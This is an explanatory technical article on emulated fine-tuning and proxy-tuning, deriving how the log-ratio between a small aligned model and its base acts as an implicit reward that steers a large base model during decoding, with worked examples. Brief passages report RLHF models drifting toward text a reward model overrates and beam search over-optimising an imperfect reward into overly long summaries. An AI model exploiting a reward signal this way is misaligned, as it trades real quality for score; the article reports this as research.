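# Extracting an implicit reward from small aligned language models and applying it to a large model during decoding

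## The models and probabilities involved

Emulated fine-tuning and proxy-tuning are two names for nearly the same technique, which changes what a large language model writes without changing the model itself. The technique also uses two much smaller models. One has had only its initial training, and the other is a copy of it that was trained further to answer questions and follow instructions. At each step of the writing, a program calculates the factor by which the further training raised or lowered the small model's probability for each possible next piece of text, then multiplies the large model's probability for that piece by the same factor. *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models* (Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) introduced the first name, and *Tuning Language Models by Proxy* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2024) introduced the second.

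### Tokens, logits and decoding

The units in which a language model handles text are tokens. Xiao and Zhu (2025), in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, sometimes use "token" and "word" interchangeably, while noting that the two differ slightly in meaning. Many tokens are only parts of words. Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Decoding*, give the example of "unicorn", which consists of the two tokens "unic" and "orn". Given a prompt and whatever text already follows it, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, a fixed list that usually runs to tens of thousands of entries. If x is the prompt and y a response made of the tokens y_1, y_2 and so on, the probability of the whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed with the earlier ones in view:

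p(y | x) = p(y_1 | x) × p(y_2 | x, y_1) × p(y_3 | x, y_1, y_2) × …

The logarithm of that product is a sum, so one can compare two models on a whole response by comparing them token by token and adding up the results.

The model's last computation yields logits: one number for each token, positive or negative, on no fixed scale. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the total. For a token v with logit z_v,

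p(v) = exp(z_v) / Σ_u exp(z_u),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose only three tokens existed, "coffee", "tea" and "soup", with logits 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and the probabilities come out at 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Adding 5 to all three logits would change nothing, because the common factor cancels in the division. A logit is therefore the logarithm of a probability plus a constant that is the same for every token at that step. This is why Mitchell and colleagues can write their method in log-probabilities, and the proxy-tuning paper can use logits, while both describe the same calculation.

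A program then picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again, in a loop called decoding. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token every time. In an example from *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023), it continues "I am sleepy. I start a pot of" with "coffee". Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so "tea" would come up about one time in four in the toy vocabulary. Users can sharpen or flatten the distribution with a temperature, a number that divides the logits before the softmax, and many systems also discard the least probable tokens before drawing. As *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) points out, greedy decoding maximises only the probability of the next token. It can therefore miss the most probable response, because the most probable first token can lead into an improbable sentence.

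### Base models and aligned models

In pretraining, developers train a model to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet. The resulting base model contains a great deal of information, but it continues documents and does not reliably answer questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows how further training changes this with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base continues with George W. Bush, then adds text about the governor of Florida, a deadline under an internet gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which has had further training, gives only Bush's name and his dates in office.

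Here, an aligned model is a base model that has had further training. That training may teach polite and harmless conversation, but some proxy-tuning experiments use a model further trained on Python code or arithmetic problems in the same role.

Developers can do this training in several ways. Supervised fine-tuning continues next-token prediction on curated prompts with good responses. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts with people's judgements of which of two responses is better. Developers fit a reward model to those judgements so that it can give any response a numerical score, then adjust the language model until its responses score higher. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced, uses the same kind of pairs but no separate reward model. It directly adjusts the language model to raise the probability of the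 preferred response relative to the rejected one.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) showed how much alignment can matter to users. Human labellers preferred the outputs of an aligned model with 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion. Their preference gives no reason to think that the small model had acquired the large one's store of facts. Combining the two sizes is appealing because it could add the small model's alignment to the large model's knowledge.

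RLHF usually includes a brake. If training pursued the reward alone, the language model could drift towards text that the reward model overrates, so developers subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model, often the model as supervised fine-tuning left it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this as the standard reason for the penalty. The measure of the move is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two probability distributions P and Q over the same outcomes,

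KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ_i P(i) log( P(i) / Q(i) ).

KL(P ‖ Q) is the average, weighted by the probabilities of P, of the logarithm of how many times more probable each outcome is under P than under Q. It is zero if the distributions agree everywhere and positive otherwise. If Q gives "coffee" and "tea" 0.5 each and P gives them 0.9 and 0.1, then KL(P ‖ Q) is 0.9 log 1.8 + 0.1 log 0.2, or about 0.37 with natural logarithms. The order matters, since KL(Q ‖ P) is about 0.51. In RLHF, P belongs to the model in training and Q to the reference model, and a weight β sets how strongly divergence is penalized. A large β keeps the tuned model close to where it began. The logarithm being averaged is the log-ratio, which emulated fine-tuning and proxy-tuning extract from a small aligned model and its base.

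The technique makes most sense if a model's knowledge comes mainly from pretraining and later training mainly selects how it responds. Mitchell and colleagues describe this as a common intuition that few people had tested. Its strong form, the "superficial alignment hypothesis", holds that alignment is largely a matter of style and that a small set of examples is enough to produce it. Lambert rejects this form, arguing that reinforcement learning on mathematics problems can get a base model to produce long chains of reasoning and score higher across a range of reasoning tests, which is hard to explain as a change in style. He is more sympathetic to a milder view, that later training draws out abilities latent in the base model, but he expects it to hold mainly for lighter training recipes and less well for frontier models, where reinforcement learning now takes a growing share of the compute.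 The first experiments with emulated fine-tuning and proxy-tuning used chat models from before that growth.

### One large model and a small pair

Aligning a large model directly takes hardware that few groups have. Lambert reproduces the computing figures for Olmo 3 Think, an open model with 32 billion parameters. For supervised fine-tuning, its developers tried four learning rates in parallel, each on 256 GPUs for 36 hours, which took about 37,000 GPU-hours in total. They later continued their best reinforcement learning run for another 21 days on 224 GPUs, which took roughly 113,000 more. Finding a good recipe can easily take 10 to 100 times as much computing as the final few runs. Falcon-180B, the largest base model in the emulated fine-tuning experiments, has 180 billion parameters, more than five times as many as Olmo 3 Think.

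Outsiders cannot adjust the weights of a closed model such as GPT-4, but they can still shift its next-token probabilities if the owner lets them see those. Organisations publish many small models, often in both base and aligned versions, and far more people can tune a small model than a large one. Many large base models are also freely available.

The method involves three models. The two founding papers use different names for them, but both use the Llama 2 family, which includes an example of each.

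| Symbol | Model | Name in emulated fine-tuning | Name in proxy-tuning | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p_L | large base model | large pre-trained model | base model | Llama 2 70B |
| p_S | small base model | small pre-trained model | anti-expert | Llama 2 7B |
| p_S+ | small aligned model | small fine-tuned model | expert | Llama 2 7B Chat |

None of the three models changes during decoding. For every new token, the program feeds them all the same text, subtracts the small base model's scores from the small aligned model's, and adds the difference to the large base model's scores. Mitchell and colleagues illustrate this with a question about where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. The small base model gives high probability to his year of birth and to two different cities. The small aligned model favours the cities over the year, as the question requires, but does not reliably favour the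 right city. The large base model favours the right city over the wrong one but still gives the year a good deal of probability. The year is less probable under p_S+ than under p_S, and the cities are more probable. Applying that change to p_L makes the right city the most probable answer. The example is idealised, in that the small pair contributes only the form of the answer and the large model only the fact.

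Llama 2 also includes an aligned 70B model. Someone who has that model has little need to imitate it, but researchers need it to measure how close the imitation comes to a directly tuned large model.

### Earlier methods and the two names

Arithmetic on the outputs of several models is older than either name. The proxy-tuning paper credits Dou and colleagues with a brief trial of the idea in machine translation in 2019, but takes its formula from Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*. (Alisa Liu is the first author of both papers.) DExperts steers a base model with an "expert", a model tuned on desirable text, and an "anti-expert", a model tuned on undesirable text. If z, z⁺ and z⁻ are the logits of the base model, the expert and the anti-expert, the new probabilities are

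softmax( z + α(z⁺ − z⁻) ),

where the strength α controls how hard the pair pushes.

In the main experiment, the base model was GPT-2 Large. The team trained the expert on about 1.4 million non-toxic online comments and the anti-expert on about 160,000 toxic ones, then generated 25 continuations for each of 10,000 harmless prompts. Unsteered, GPT-2 produced at least one toxic continuation for 52% of the prompts. This fell to 12.8% with an expert and anti-expert built on GPT-2 Large, and to 11.8% with a pair built on the much smaller GPT-2 Small, so the experts did not have to match the base model in size. The small pair reduced fluency more, at least by a rough automatic measure. The toxicity figures are also automatic, and human raters saw a more modest gain, judging the steered text less toxic than GPT-2's only 10% more often than the reverse. The method also worked on GPT-3 Ada, through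 an interface that exposed only the 100 most probable tokens at each step.

Contrastive decoding uses no aligned model. Li and colleagues subtracted the log-probabilities of a small base model, such as OPT-125M, from those of a large one, OPT-13B, reasoning that repetition and drifting off topic are more common in small models. Any method based on probability ratios can favor a bad token when both probabilities are tiny. In one context, the nonsensical token "NetMessage" had a probability of 3 × 10⁻⁹ under the large model and 8 × 10⁻¹⁴ under the small one. The first is about 37,000 times the second, so "NetMessage" scored higher than every sensible continuation. Li and colleagues therefore considered only tokens with at least a tenth of the probability of the large model's most likely token.

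Emulated fine-tuning, introduced in an October 2023 paper, came out of work on reinforcement learning. Five of the six people who wrote the DPO paper also wrote this one, and they used the same mathematics to treat the difference between an aligned model and its base as a reward. Their main aim was scientific, to learn what a model gains from pretraining at a larger scale and what it gains from fine-tuning at a larger scale. The method can therefore apply a large model's fine-tuning to a small base model, or a small model's fine-tuning to a large base model. Mitchell and colleagues call the second case up-scaling and consider it more practical, because the first requires a large aligned model that one could simply use instead.

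Proxy-tuning followed in January 2024. It aimed to come as close as possible to a directly tuned large model on standard benchmarks, even when the large model's weights are private. Liu and colleagues kept the DExperts formula but left out the strength setting in their main experiments, which amounts to α = 1. They also replaced the anti-expert, a model of bad text in DExperts, with the small untuned base model. They observe that the terms can be regrouped in logits: large base + (small aligned − small base) = small aligned + (large base − small base). The bracket on the right-hand side is the contrast between sizes that contrastive decoding uses, so the method can also be read as starting from the small aligned model and adding the benefit of larger pretraining.

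## How the difference between two small models becomes a reward

Developers usually choose a reward first, then train an aligned model to maximize it under a KL penalty. If training found the best model for that reward and penalty, anyone who has the aligned model and its base can work backward and calculate the reward from their probabilities, up to a scale factor and a per-prompt constant. This result is the justification for emulated fine-tuning.

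### The best model under a KL penalty

Take a single prompt x and write r(x, y) for the reward of a response y. Training searches for a model π that makes

E_π[ r(x, y) ] − β KL( π ‖ p_S )

as large as possible. The first term is the average reward of responses drawn from π, and the second is the penalty for moving away from the small base model. Without the penalty, the best π would write the single highest-scoring response every time. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse, and point out that it would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. With the penalty, the best model is

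p_opt(y | x) = p_S(y | x) × exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x).

To get it, one multiplies the base probability of every response by exp(r/β), then divides by whatever number makes the results sum to one. That number is the partition function,

Z(x) = Σ_y p_S(y | x) × exp( r(x, y)/β ),

where the sum runs over every possible response to the prompt.

The proof takes a few lines, which Rafailov and colleagues set out in the appendix to the DPO paper. The KL divergence is itself an average over responses drawn from π, so the whole objective is the average of r − β log(π/p_S). Because r equals β log exp(r/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm, and the objective becomes −β times the average of log( π / (p_S exp(r/β)) ). The denominator there is Z(x) times p_opt. Taking Z(x) out of the logarithm leaves

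objective = β log Z(x) − β KL( π ‖ p_opt ).

Only the KL divergence depends on π, and it reaches its minimum of zero when π = p_opt. The best choice is therefore p_opt, which scores β log Z(x). This result is older than its use on language models. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026), which repeats the proof, traces it to work on control as inference, a field that treats choosing actions as a probability problem.

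Suppose someone asks for the capital of Australia and only two responses are possible, "Canberra" with a reward of 1 and "Sydney" with a reward of 0. The base model gives each a probability of 0.5, and β is 0.5.

| Response | Reward | p_S | p_S × exp(r/β) | p_opt | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 1 | 0.5 | 3.695 | 0.881 | 0.566 |
| Sydney | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.119 | −1.434 |

The fourth column sums to Z(x) = 4.195, and dividing each entry by this sum gives the fifth column. The optimal model still answers "Sydney" about one time in eight. Its average reward is 0.881 and its penalty is 0.164, for a score of 0.717. A model that always answered "Canberra" would get the full reward of 1, but its penalty would be 0.347, for a score of 0.653. The unchanged base model scores 0.5.

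### Working back from the model to the reward

Taking logarithms in the formula for p_opt and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the two models:

r(x, y) = β log( p_opt(y | x) / p_S(y | x) ) + β log Z(x).

In the example, β log Z(x) is 0.717. The reward is therefore 0.5 × 0.566 + 0.717 = 1 for "Canberra" and 0.5 × (−1.434) + 0.717 = 0 for "Sydney". These are the rewards the example started with.

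With a real model nobody can compute the last term. If the vocabulary has 30,000 tokens, there are roughly 10^448 responses of 100 tokens, and Z(x) is a sum over all of them and over every other length as well. But Z(x) depends on the prompt alone. If one response to a prompt is compared with another, the same β log Z(x) appears on both sides and drops out:

r(x, y_1) − r(x, y_2) = β × (log-ratio of y_1 − log-ratio of y_2).

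The log-ratios for the two cities differ by 2.000. Half of that is 1, which equals the true difference in reward, and calculating it doesn't require Z(x).

DPO depends on the same cancellation. Developers of reward models usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that people prefer y_1 to y_2 is 1 / (1 + exp(−d)), where d is the difference in reward. A difference of 1 gives a probability of 0.73. Since only the difference matters, Rafailov and colleagues could substitute β times the difference in log-ratios and fit the language model directly to people's choices. Training gives the most weight to pairs that the current log-ratios rank incorrectly. For a model trained this way, β times the log-ratio is the fitted reward.

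The log-ratio determines the reward only up to a constant that depends on the prompt. Adding 10 to the reward of every response to a prompt changes neither the optimum nor the preferences that Bradley–Terry predicts, so neither can be used to detect the addition. Rafailov and colleagues treat two rewards as equivalent if they differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt. They prove that each family of equivalent rewards has exactly one member of the form β × log-ratio, the one for which Z(x) is 1. The log-ratio can therefore rank responses to the same prompt, but a log-ratio of 3 on one prompt and 1 on another doesn't show which response is better.

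Averaged over text that the base model writes, the log-ratio is negative unless the two models are identical, because the average is −KL(p_S ‖ p_S+). Zero therefore does not separate good responses from bad ones. In the two-city example, the average is −0.434. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) uses this fact to explain why the probability of preferred responses often falls during DPO training, along with that of rejected ones. Developers commonly fine-tune the reference model on the preferred responses first. The average log-ratio of such responses then has to fall as the model moves away from the reference, even while the gap between preferred and rejected responses grows.

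An aligned model and its base also don't determine the scale of the reward. They determine only r/β, so the log-ratios of the two cities would fit a reward gap of 0.2 with β = 0.1 just as well as a gap of 1 with β = 0.5. Someone who downloads the two models may not know which β was used in training (Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summaries). Mitchell and colleagues avoid the problem by taking the plain log-ratio as the reward, which amounts to setting β to 1. This choice doesn't harm decoding, because the formula for the optimum uses the reward only after dividing it by β.

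### When the log-ratio is the training reward

So far p_opt has been the exact optimum for a known reward. Emulated fine-tuning instead starts with an already trained small aligned model, p_S+, whose training method may be unknown. Mitchell and colleagues justify applying emulated fine-tuning to any fine-tuned model by defining the reward as the log-ratio of that model's probability to its base model's. With this reward and β = 1, the formula for the optimum multiplies the base probability p_S by the exponential of log(p_S+/p_S), which gives p_S+. These probabilities already sum to one, so Z(x) is 1 and the optimum is p_S+ itself.

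The argument is correct for every pair of models in which the base gives each response some probability, as a softmax always does. It holds even for a model tuned to write insults, or one reduced to gibberish by a bug in the training code, because the reward is defined so that each model is the best possible one for its own log-ratio. The identity therefore cannot show that the log-ratio matches the reward developers intended, or what people want. That requires the further premise that training against the intended reward reached its optimum. Emulated fine-tuning doesn't need this premise if it aims only to copy a change in behaviour from one model to another. Using the log-ratio to judge quality does require it, and how well the log-ratio does this has to be tested by experiment.

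There is good evidence that training can fall short of the optimum. In the DPO paper, Rafailov and colleagues tested this on movie reviews, with a sentiment classifier as the true reward, so they could measure exactly how much reward a model earned for a given KL divergence from its reference. Across 22 training runs, DPO earned more reward at every level of divergence than proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the usual reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF, even when PPO had direct access to the classifier. Both methods pursue the same objective, so the PPO models must have been some way below the optimum, and their log-ratios would not have recovered the classifier's scores exactly.

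Some developers also stop training early, and *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that an explicit KL penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping once the divergence reaches some limit. The equivalence between training and the formula holds as training converges, so the log-ratio of a model stopped before then reflects the path of training as well as the reward. Korbak and colleagues raise a separate problem, that the optimum may be a distribution that no setting of the network's weights can produce. This seems more serious for small models, which have fewer weights to adjust.

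Even if training were perfect, the difference between the two models would recover only the reward that the developers used. In RLHF, that reward comes from a reward model, which has its own errors and is trained on noisy human judgements. Korbak and colleagues cite two well-known projects in which annotators agreed with one another 68% and 72% of the time.

The choice of base model matters here as well. Llama 2 Chat went through supervised fine-tuning and then RLHF. If its developers measured the KL penalty from the supervised model, as is usual, then the log-ratio of the chat model to the pretrained one is a sum of two parts:

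log( p_chat / p_pretrained ) = log( p_chat / p_supervised ) + log( p_supervised / p_pretrained ).

Only the first part comes from the reward. To isolate it, one can use the supervised model as the small base model, if its developers have released it. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024) did this in *Weak-to-Strong Search*, pairing the 7B Tulu 2 model trained with DPO with its pre-DPO version. For up-scaling, though, the second part is useful because a large pretrained model has had no supervised fine-tuning and needs the effect of both stages.

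### Pairs made by supervised fine-tuning

Two of the three model families in the emulated fine-tuning experiments were trained without a reward. Vicuna, which served as the aligned version of Llama 1, was trained on ChatGPT conversations that users had shared publicly, and the chat versions of Falcon were trained on similar dialogues. It is therefore not obvious in what sense the log-ratio between these models and their base versions contains a reward.

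Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to match the distribution of the demonstrations. As Korbak and colleagues observe, it minimises a KL divergence with the data first and the model second, the reverse of the order in RLHF. If training succeeded completely, p_S+ would equal the distribution of the demonstrations, and the log-ratio of a response would be the logarithm of how many times more probable it is among the demonstrations than in the base model's output. The log-ratio would then be high for anything that distinguishes the demonstrations from that output. For Vicuna, that would include answering the question and stopping afterwards, but also ChatGPT's habitual phrases and any mistakes that are more common in its responses than in ordinary web text. Supervised fine-tuning doesn't compare good responses with bad ones, so the log-ratio cannot distinguish what makes the demonstrations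 good from what only makes them recognisable.

Bayesian inference offers a more natural reading than reinforcement learning does, and Mitchell and colleagues give it as an alternative basis for their method. Bayes' rule starts from a prior distribution, multiplies the probability of each possibility by how well it accounts for some evidence, and rescales to obtain a posterior. The formula for p_opt has exactly this form, with the base model as the prior and exp(r/β) as the weight of evidence. Korbak and colleagues make the evidence concrete by supposing, with β = 1, that r(y) is the logarithm of the probability that text y is inoffensive. The optimum is then the base model's distribution conditioned on the text being inoffensive, and

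log-ratio of y = log P(inoffensive | y) − log P(inoffensive),

where the last term is the logarithm of the proportion of the base model's text that is inoffensive. If that proportion is 90%, a response that is certainly inoffensive has a log-ratio of log(1/0.9), or about 0.11. One with only a 9% chance of being inoffensive has log(0.09/0.9), about −2.30. The constant that reinforcement learning leaves as an awkward sum over all responses is here just the base rate.

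For a supervised pair, the evidence would be that the text came from the demonstrations. The log-ratio then measures how much reading a response should raise or lower one's confidence that it came from them. This interpretation suits the idea that fine-tuning selects from what a base model can already write. It fits less well when the demonstrations contain text the base model would almost never produce, because fine-tuning then has very little prior probability to select from.

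Other researchers have looked for a reward in the supervised objective itself. *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data* (2024) sets up a problem in which a reward must favour human demonstrations over the model's own responses, and uses the inverted formula to reduce this to a single update. The update raises the log-ratio of the demonstration and lowers that of a response sampled from the model. The second part has no effect on average because the model's probabilities always sum to one, so only the ordinary supervised update remains. In *Beyond Imitation*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) reach a related conclusion by proving that supervised fine-tuning is a special case of inverse Q-learning, which infers a reward from an expert's behaviour. These results give "reward" a definite meaning for supervised pairs, but it is still a reward for resembling the demonstrators.

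*Implicit Reward as the Bridge* (2025) assumes that the starting model is already optimal for some unknown reward, which may be very different from the one that matters for the task. It describes supervised fine-tuning as bringing the reward into a reasonable range so that DPO can refine it. In its experiment, a measure based on the logits of the first response token rose quickly and levelled off by about 150 training steps. When DPO was applied to successive checkpoints, the resulting models improved on a similar schedule. The measure is an imperfect indicator of the reward, because adding a constant to every logit would change the measure without changing the model's probabilities.

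### Dividing the reward among tokens

A reward model normally scores finished responses, but during decoding a program has to choose each token before the response is finished. The log-ratio is useful here because it is a sum with one term for each token. Rafailov and colleagues showed in 2024 that each term also has a meaning on its own, which was already standard in reinforcement learning.

They treat writing as a sequence of decisions. The state s is the prompt and the text so far, the action is the next token v, and the new state is simply s with v on the end. Two functions describe how good a position is. The value V(s) is the best score obtainable from s onwards, meaning the expected reward minus the KL penalty still to be paid. Q(s, v) is the score after committing to the token v:

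Q(s, v) = r(s, v) + V(s followed by v),

where r(s, v) is any reward paid for that token, usually zero until the token that ends the response. The two are linked by

V(s) = β log Σ_v p_S(v | s) exp( Q(s, v)/β ).

This is the earlier result again at the scale of one token. The best achievable score for a whole response was β log Z(x), and V(x), the value before any text exists, is the same number. The optimum also has the same form as before, p_opt(v | s) = p_S(v | s) exp( (Q(s, v) − V(s))/β ), and taking logarithms gives

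β log( p_opt(v | s) / p_S(v | s) ) = Q(s, v) − V(s).

Reinforcement learning calls the right-hand side the advantage of an action: how much better or worse things stand after choosing it than they stood before. (The paper's own Q has an extra term, β log p_S(v | s). With that term kept separate, the advantage is exactly β times the token's log-ratio.)

An extension of the question about Australia shows this. Suppose the response begins with either "It's" or "What", each with a base probability of 0.5. "Canberra" or "Sydney" follows "It's", with the same probabilities and rewards as before. After "What", the base model writes another quiz question, which has a reward of 0. If each of these words is one token and β is still 0.5, the values are as follows.

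| Text so far | V before the token | Next token | p_opt | β × log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.477 | It's | 0.808 | 0.240 |
| none | 0.477 | What | 0.192 | −0.477 |
| It's | 0.717 | Canberra | 0.881 | 0.283 |
| It's | 0.717 | Sydney | 0.119 | −0.717 |

"It's" earns no reward, but its log-ratio is positive because it can lead to a response that does, which raises the value from 0.477 to 0.717. "Sydney" then reduces the value to 0. The log-ratios add up to 0.523 for "It's Canberra" and −0.477 for both "It's Sydney" and the quiz question, so the correct response scores 1 higher than the others, as it should.

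Adding up advantages along a response makes the intermediate values cancel, since each token's V after is the next token's V before. Zhou and colleagues write out the result for a reward paid only at the end. For an unfinished response y′,

β × (sum of its token log-ratios) = V(x, y′) − V(x),

and for a finished one the reward r(x, y) takes the place of V(x, y′). As V(x) is the same for every response to a prompt, the running total of log-ratios ranks unfinished responses by how promising they are. In this way a reward defined only on finished text becomes a signal at every token, which researchers call a dense reward. A program that searched for good responses using an ordinary reward model would need a separately trained value function to do the same job. Here the work was done during alignment: a model cannot have the right probability for "It's" unless its training has taken into account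 what is likely to follow.

The qualifications about whole responses also apply to partial ones. For any pair of small models, the running total is the exact value function for the reward defined by that pair's log-ratio, but it is the value function for the developers' reward only if training reached the optimum. The running total also depends on how the small base model would continue the text. A large base model would continue it differently, which is one reason up-scaling is approximate.

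The split also doesn't determine which token earned the reward. Suppose one annotator gives a reward of 1 at the end of a good response. Another does the same, but also adds some amount whenever the text reaches a promising state and deducts the same amount when it moves on. As long as these additions and deductions cancel over the whole response, both schemes lead to the same optimal model and the same preferences between responses, and so to the same log-ratios. Rafailov and colleagues prove that every family of token-level rewards equivalent in this sense contains one of the form β × log-ratio. DPO can therefore represent any such family, though the training data determine how close it gets.

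Their evidence that real models learn sensible token rewards is suggestive, but it consists of a few examples with conspicuous errors, and the paper itself describes the observations as qualitative. They trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, with DPO on people's choices between whole summaries of Reddit posts, so no one labeled individual words. They then took a correct summary of a post about a job offer and introduced two errors, changing an offer of 38,000 to 250,000 and an entry-level position to a management one. The log-ratios changed at the altered tokens and stayed much the same elsewhere. The second error stood out even though it came after the first. The appendix has similar cases, including a summary with an invented "busted knee".

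A further experiment, by Rafailov and colleagues, tested indirectly whether the running total of log-ratios tracks value. If it does, text with a high probability under the aligned model should combine high value with reasonable plausibility under the base model, so searching for the most probable response should amount to searching for a good one. The team used beam search, which keeps several unfinished responses at each step and extends the most probable. With five beams, the summaries beat the human-preferred ones 10–15% more often than with one, as judged by GPT-4. With more beams, the summaries grew much longer and the win rate fell, which the team interprets as a sign of over-optimising an imperfect reward. Zhou and colleagues tried the same search with four Llama chat models on general instructions. Win rates rose for two models and fell for the other two, by a percentage point or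 less in each case. The theory holds for exact optima, and the gains in summarisation evidently do not carry over to every model and task.

A reward defined at every token can still be very uneven. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Selective Preference Optimization via Token-Level Reward Function Estimation*, had GPT-4 assign rewards to individual tokens in 1,000 instruction-following examples. In the preferred responses, about 36% of the tokens accounted for 80% of the reward. Although those rewards came from GPT-4 rather than log-ratios, a similar pattern would make sense for a pair of small models. Most tokens in a sentence follow from grammar and the preceding text, so the aligned model and its base should assign them similar probabilities.

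The token-level result also gives proxy-tuning a reward interpretation, which its derivation from DExperts did not. Rafailov and colleagues point out that multiplying a large model's token probabilities by the ratio p_S+/p_S is the same as multiplying them by the exponential of an advantage, which relates proxy-tuning to methods that train a separate network to score each token during decoding.

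## How the reward is added to the large model's next-token probabilities

The formula for the best model under a KL penalty combines a base model with a reward, and the two need not come from models of the same size. Emulated fine-tuning takes the log-ratio of the small pair as the reward and puts the large base model in place of the small one. With β = 1, the target probability of a whole response is

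p_L(y | x) × ( p_S+(y | x) / p_S(y | x) ) / Z(x).

Z(x) equals 1 when the base model comes from the small pair, but with a base model of another size it has to be computed by summing over every possible response. To make the method practical, Mitchell and colleagues use an approximation that avoids this sum. They apply the formula to one token at a time, so the probabilities have to sum to one only over the vocabulary.

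### One decoding step

A program that writes a response this way repeats five steps:

1. Run the large base model, the small base model and the small aligned model on the prompt and whatever response already exists. Each produces a probability for every token in the vocabulary.
2. For every token v, compute score(v) = log p_L(v) + log p_S+(v) − log p_S(v).
3. Apply the softmax to the scores to turn them into probabilities.
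4. Pick a token, greedily or by sampling.
5. Append that token to all three contexts and return to step 1, unless it is the token that ends a response.

Because of step 5, all three models continue the same response, even when it contains tokens that one or two of them would rarely generate. The small aligned model never generates a separate draft. Step 2 requires the models to share a vocabulary, because subtracting one model's score from another's makes sense only if both scores are for the same token.

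Step 4 can be done in different ways. Mitchell and colleagues sampled at temperature 1 and discarded no tokens in their main experiments, while Liu and colleagues used greedy decoding to test instruction-following. In the earlier DExperts paper, Liu and colleagues discarded the base model's least probable tokens before adding the difference, so the small pair could only re-rank the more probable ones. This helps prevent nonsensical text, but it can also remove a token that the aligned behaviour requires. In one proxy-tuning experiment, the small model had learned to put four hash signs before the final answer to an arithmetic problem, which the large base model did not do. The proxy-tuning formula discards no tokens, and more than 99.7% of the steered answers followed the format.

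The two founding papers write steps 2 and 3 differently. Emulated fine-tuning works with probabilities:

p(v) = p_L(v) × ( p_S+(v) / p_S(v) ) / Σ_u p_L(u) × ( p_S+(u) / p_S(u) ).

Proxy-tuning works with logits:

p(v) = softmax( z_L + z_S+ − z_S )(v).

To see that these agree, recall that a logit is a log-probability plus a constant. Write z_L(v) = log p_L(v) + c_L, and define c_S+ and c_S in the same way for the small models. The sum of logits is then

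z_L(v) + z_S+(v) − z_S(v) = score(v) + (c_L + c_S+ − c_S).

The constants differ between models and change at every step, but within one step the bracketed term is the same for every token, so it cancels in the softmax. The probability of token v is then the exponential of score(v), which equals p_L(v) × p_S+(v) / p_S(v), divided by the sum of this quantity over the vocabulary. Rafailov and colleagues therefore treat emulated fine-tuning and proxy-tuning as a single formula.

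### Where was Yo-Yo Ma born?

To illustrate the arithmetic with the question about Yo-Yo Ma's birthplace, suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens: "Paris" (the right answer), "Beijing" and "1955" (his birth year, which the question doesn't ask for). The probabilities in this table are invented.

| Token | p_L | p_S | p_S+ | p_S+ / p_S | p_L × ratio | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 2.25 | 0.7875 | 0.818 |
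| Beijing | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 2.50 | 0.1250 | 0.130 |
| 1955 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.083 | 0.0500 | 0.052 |

The products sum to 0.9625, and dividing by that sum gives the last column. Under greedy decoding, both base models would incorrectly answer "1955" and the small aligned model would incorrectly answer "Beijing", but the combination would correctly answer "Paris". The large base model contributes the fact, since it gives Paris seven times the probability of Beijing. The small pair contributes the tendency to answer the question asked, by cutting the probability of the year to a twelfth and more than doubling that of each city.

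The ratios from the small pair slightly favour the wrong city here, which reduces the large model's odds for Paris over Beijing from 7 to 6.3. Those odds change only if alignment changed the small model's preference between the two cities. Suppose the small base model had given Paris 0.05, Beijing 0.35 and the year 0.60, and the small aligned model had given them 0.12, 0.84 and 0.04. Both small models would prefer Beijing by seven to one, but the ratios for the two cities would both be 2.4. The result would be 0.84 for Paris and 0.12 for Beijing, which keeps the odds at 7. A mistake that the small aligned model inherited from its base cancels in the division, however confident the model is in it.

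A mistake that the small model learns during alignment does not cancel out of the reward. In the table, the small base model gives the two cities equal probability. If alignment had left the small model with 0.10 for Paris, 0.85 for Beijing and 0.05 for the year, the combined probability would be 0.49 for Beijing and 0.40 for Paris, even though the large model alone gives Paris the higher probability. The method therefore works best when alignment changes only how the small model responds, not its factual knowledge.

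The small pair can affect which claims the large model makes, as well as their form. The proxy-tuning paper shows this with real logits for a question about who really caused the 9/11 attacks. The next token could begin the name "Bush" or a word for terrorists or extremists, and either continuation would be grammatical and answer the question. The large base model, Llama 2 13B, gives some probability to both the truth and the conspiracy theory. The small base model favours the conspiracy theory, while the small chat model favours the truth. Subtracting the small base model's logits from the chat model's and adding the difference to the large model's logits therefore shifts the large model to the truthful answer.

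### The same sum as a correction to the small aligned model

In log-probabilities, the regrouped formula from the proxy-tuning paper is

score(v) = log p_S+(v) + ( log p_L(v) − log p_S(v) ).

The bracketed term corrects for model size. In the Yo-Yo Ma example, the ratio p_L/p_S is 1.75 for Paris, 0.25 for Beijing and 1 for the year. Multiplying the small aligned model's probabilities by these ratios gives 0.7875, 0.125 and 0.05, as before. Both base models assign the year the same probability, so the correction doesn't change its value and only shifts probability from Beijing to Paris.

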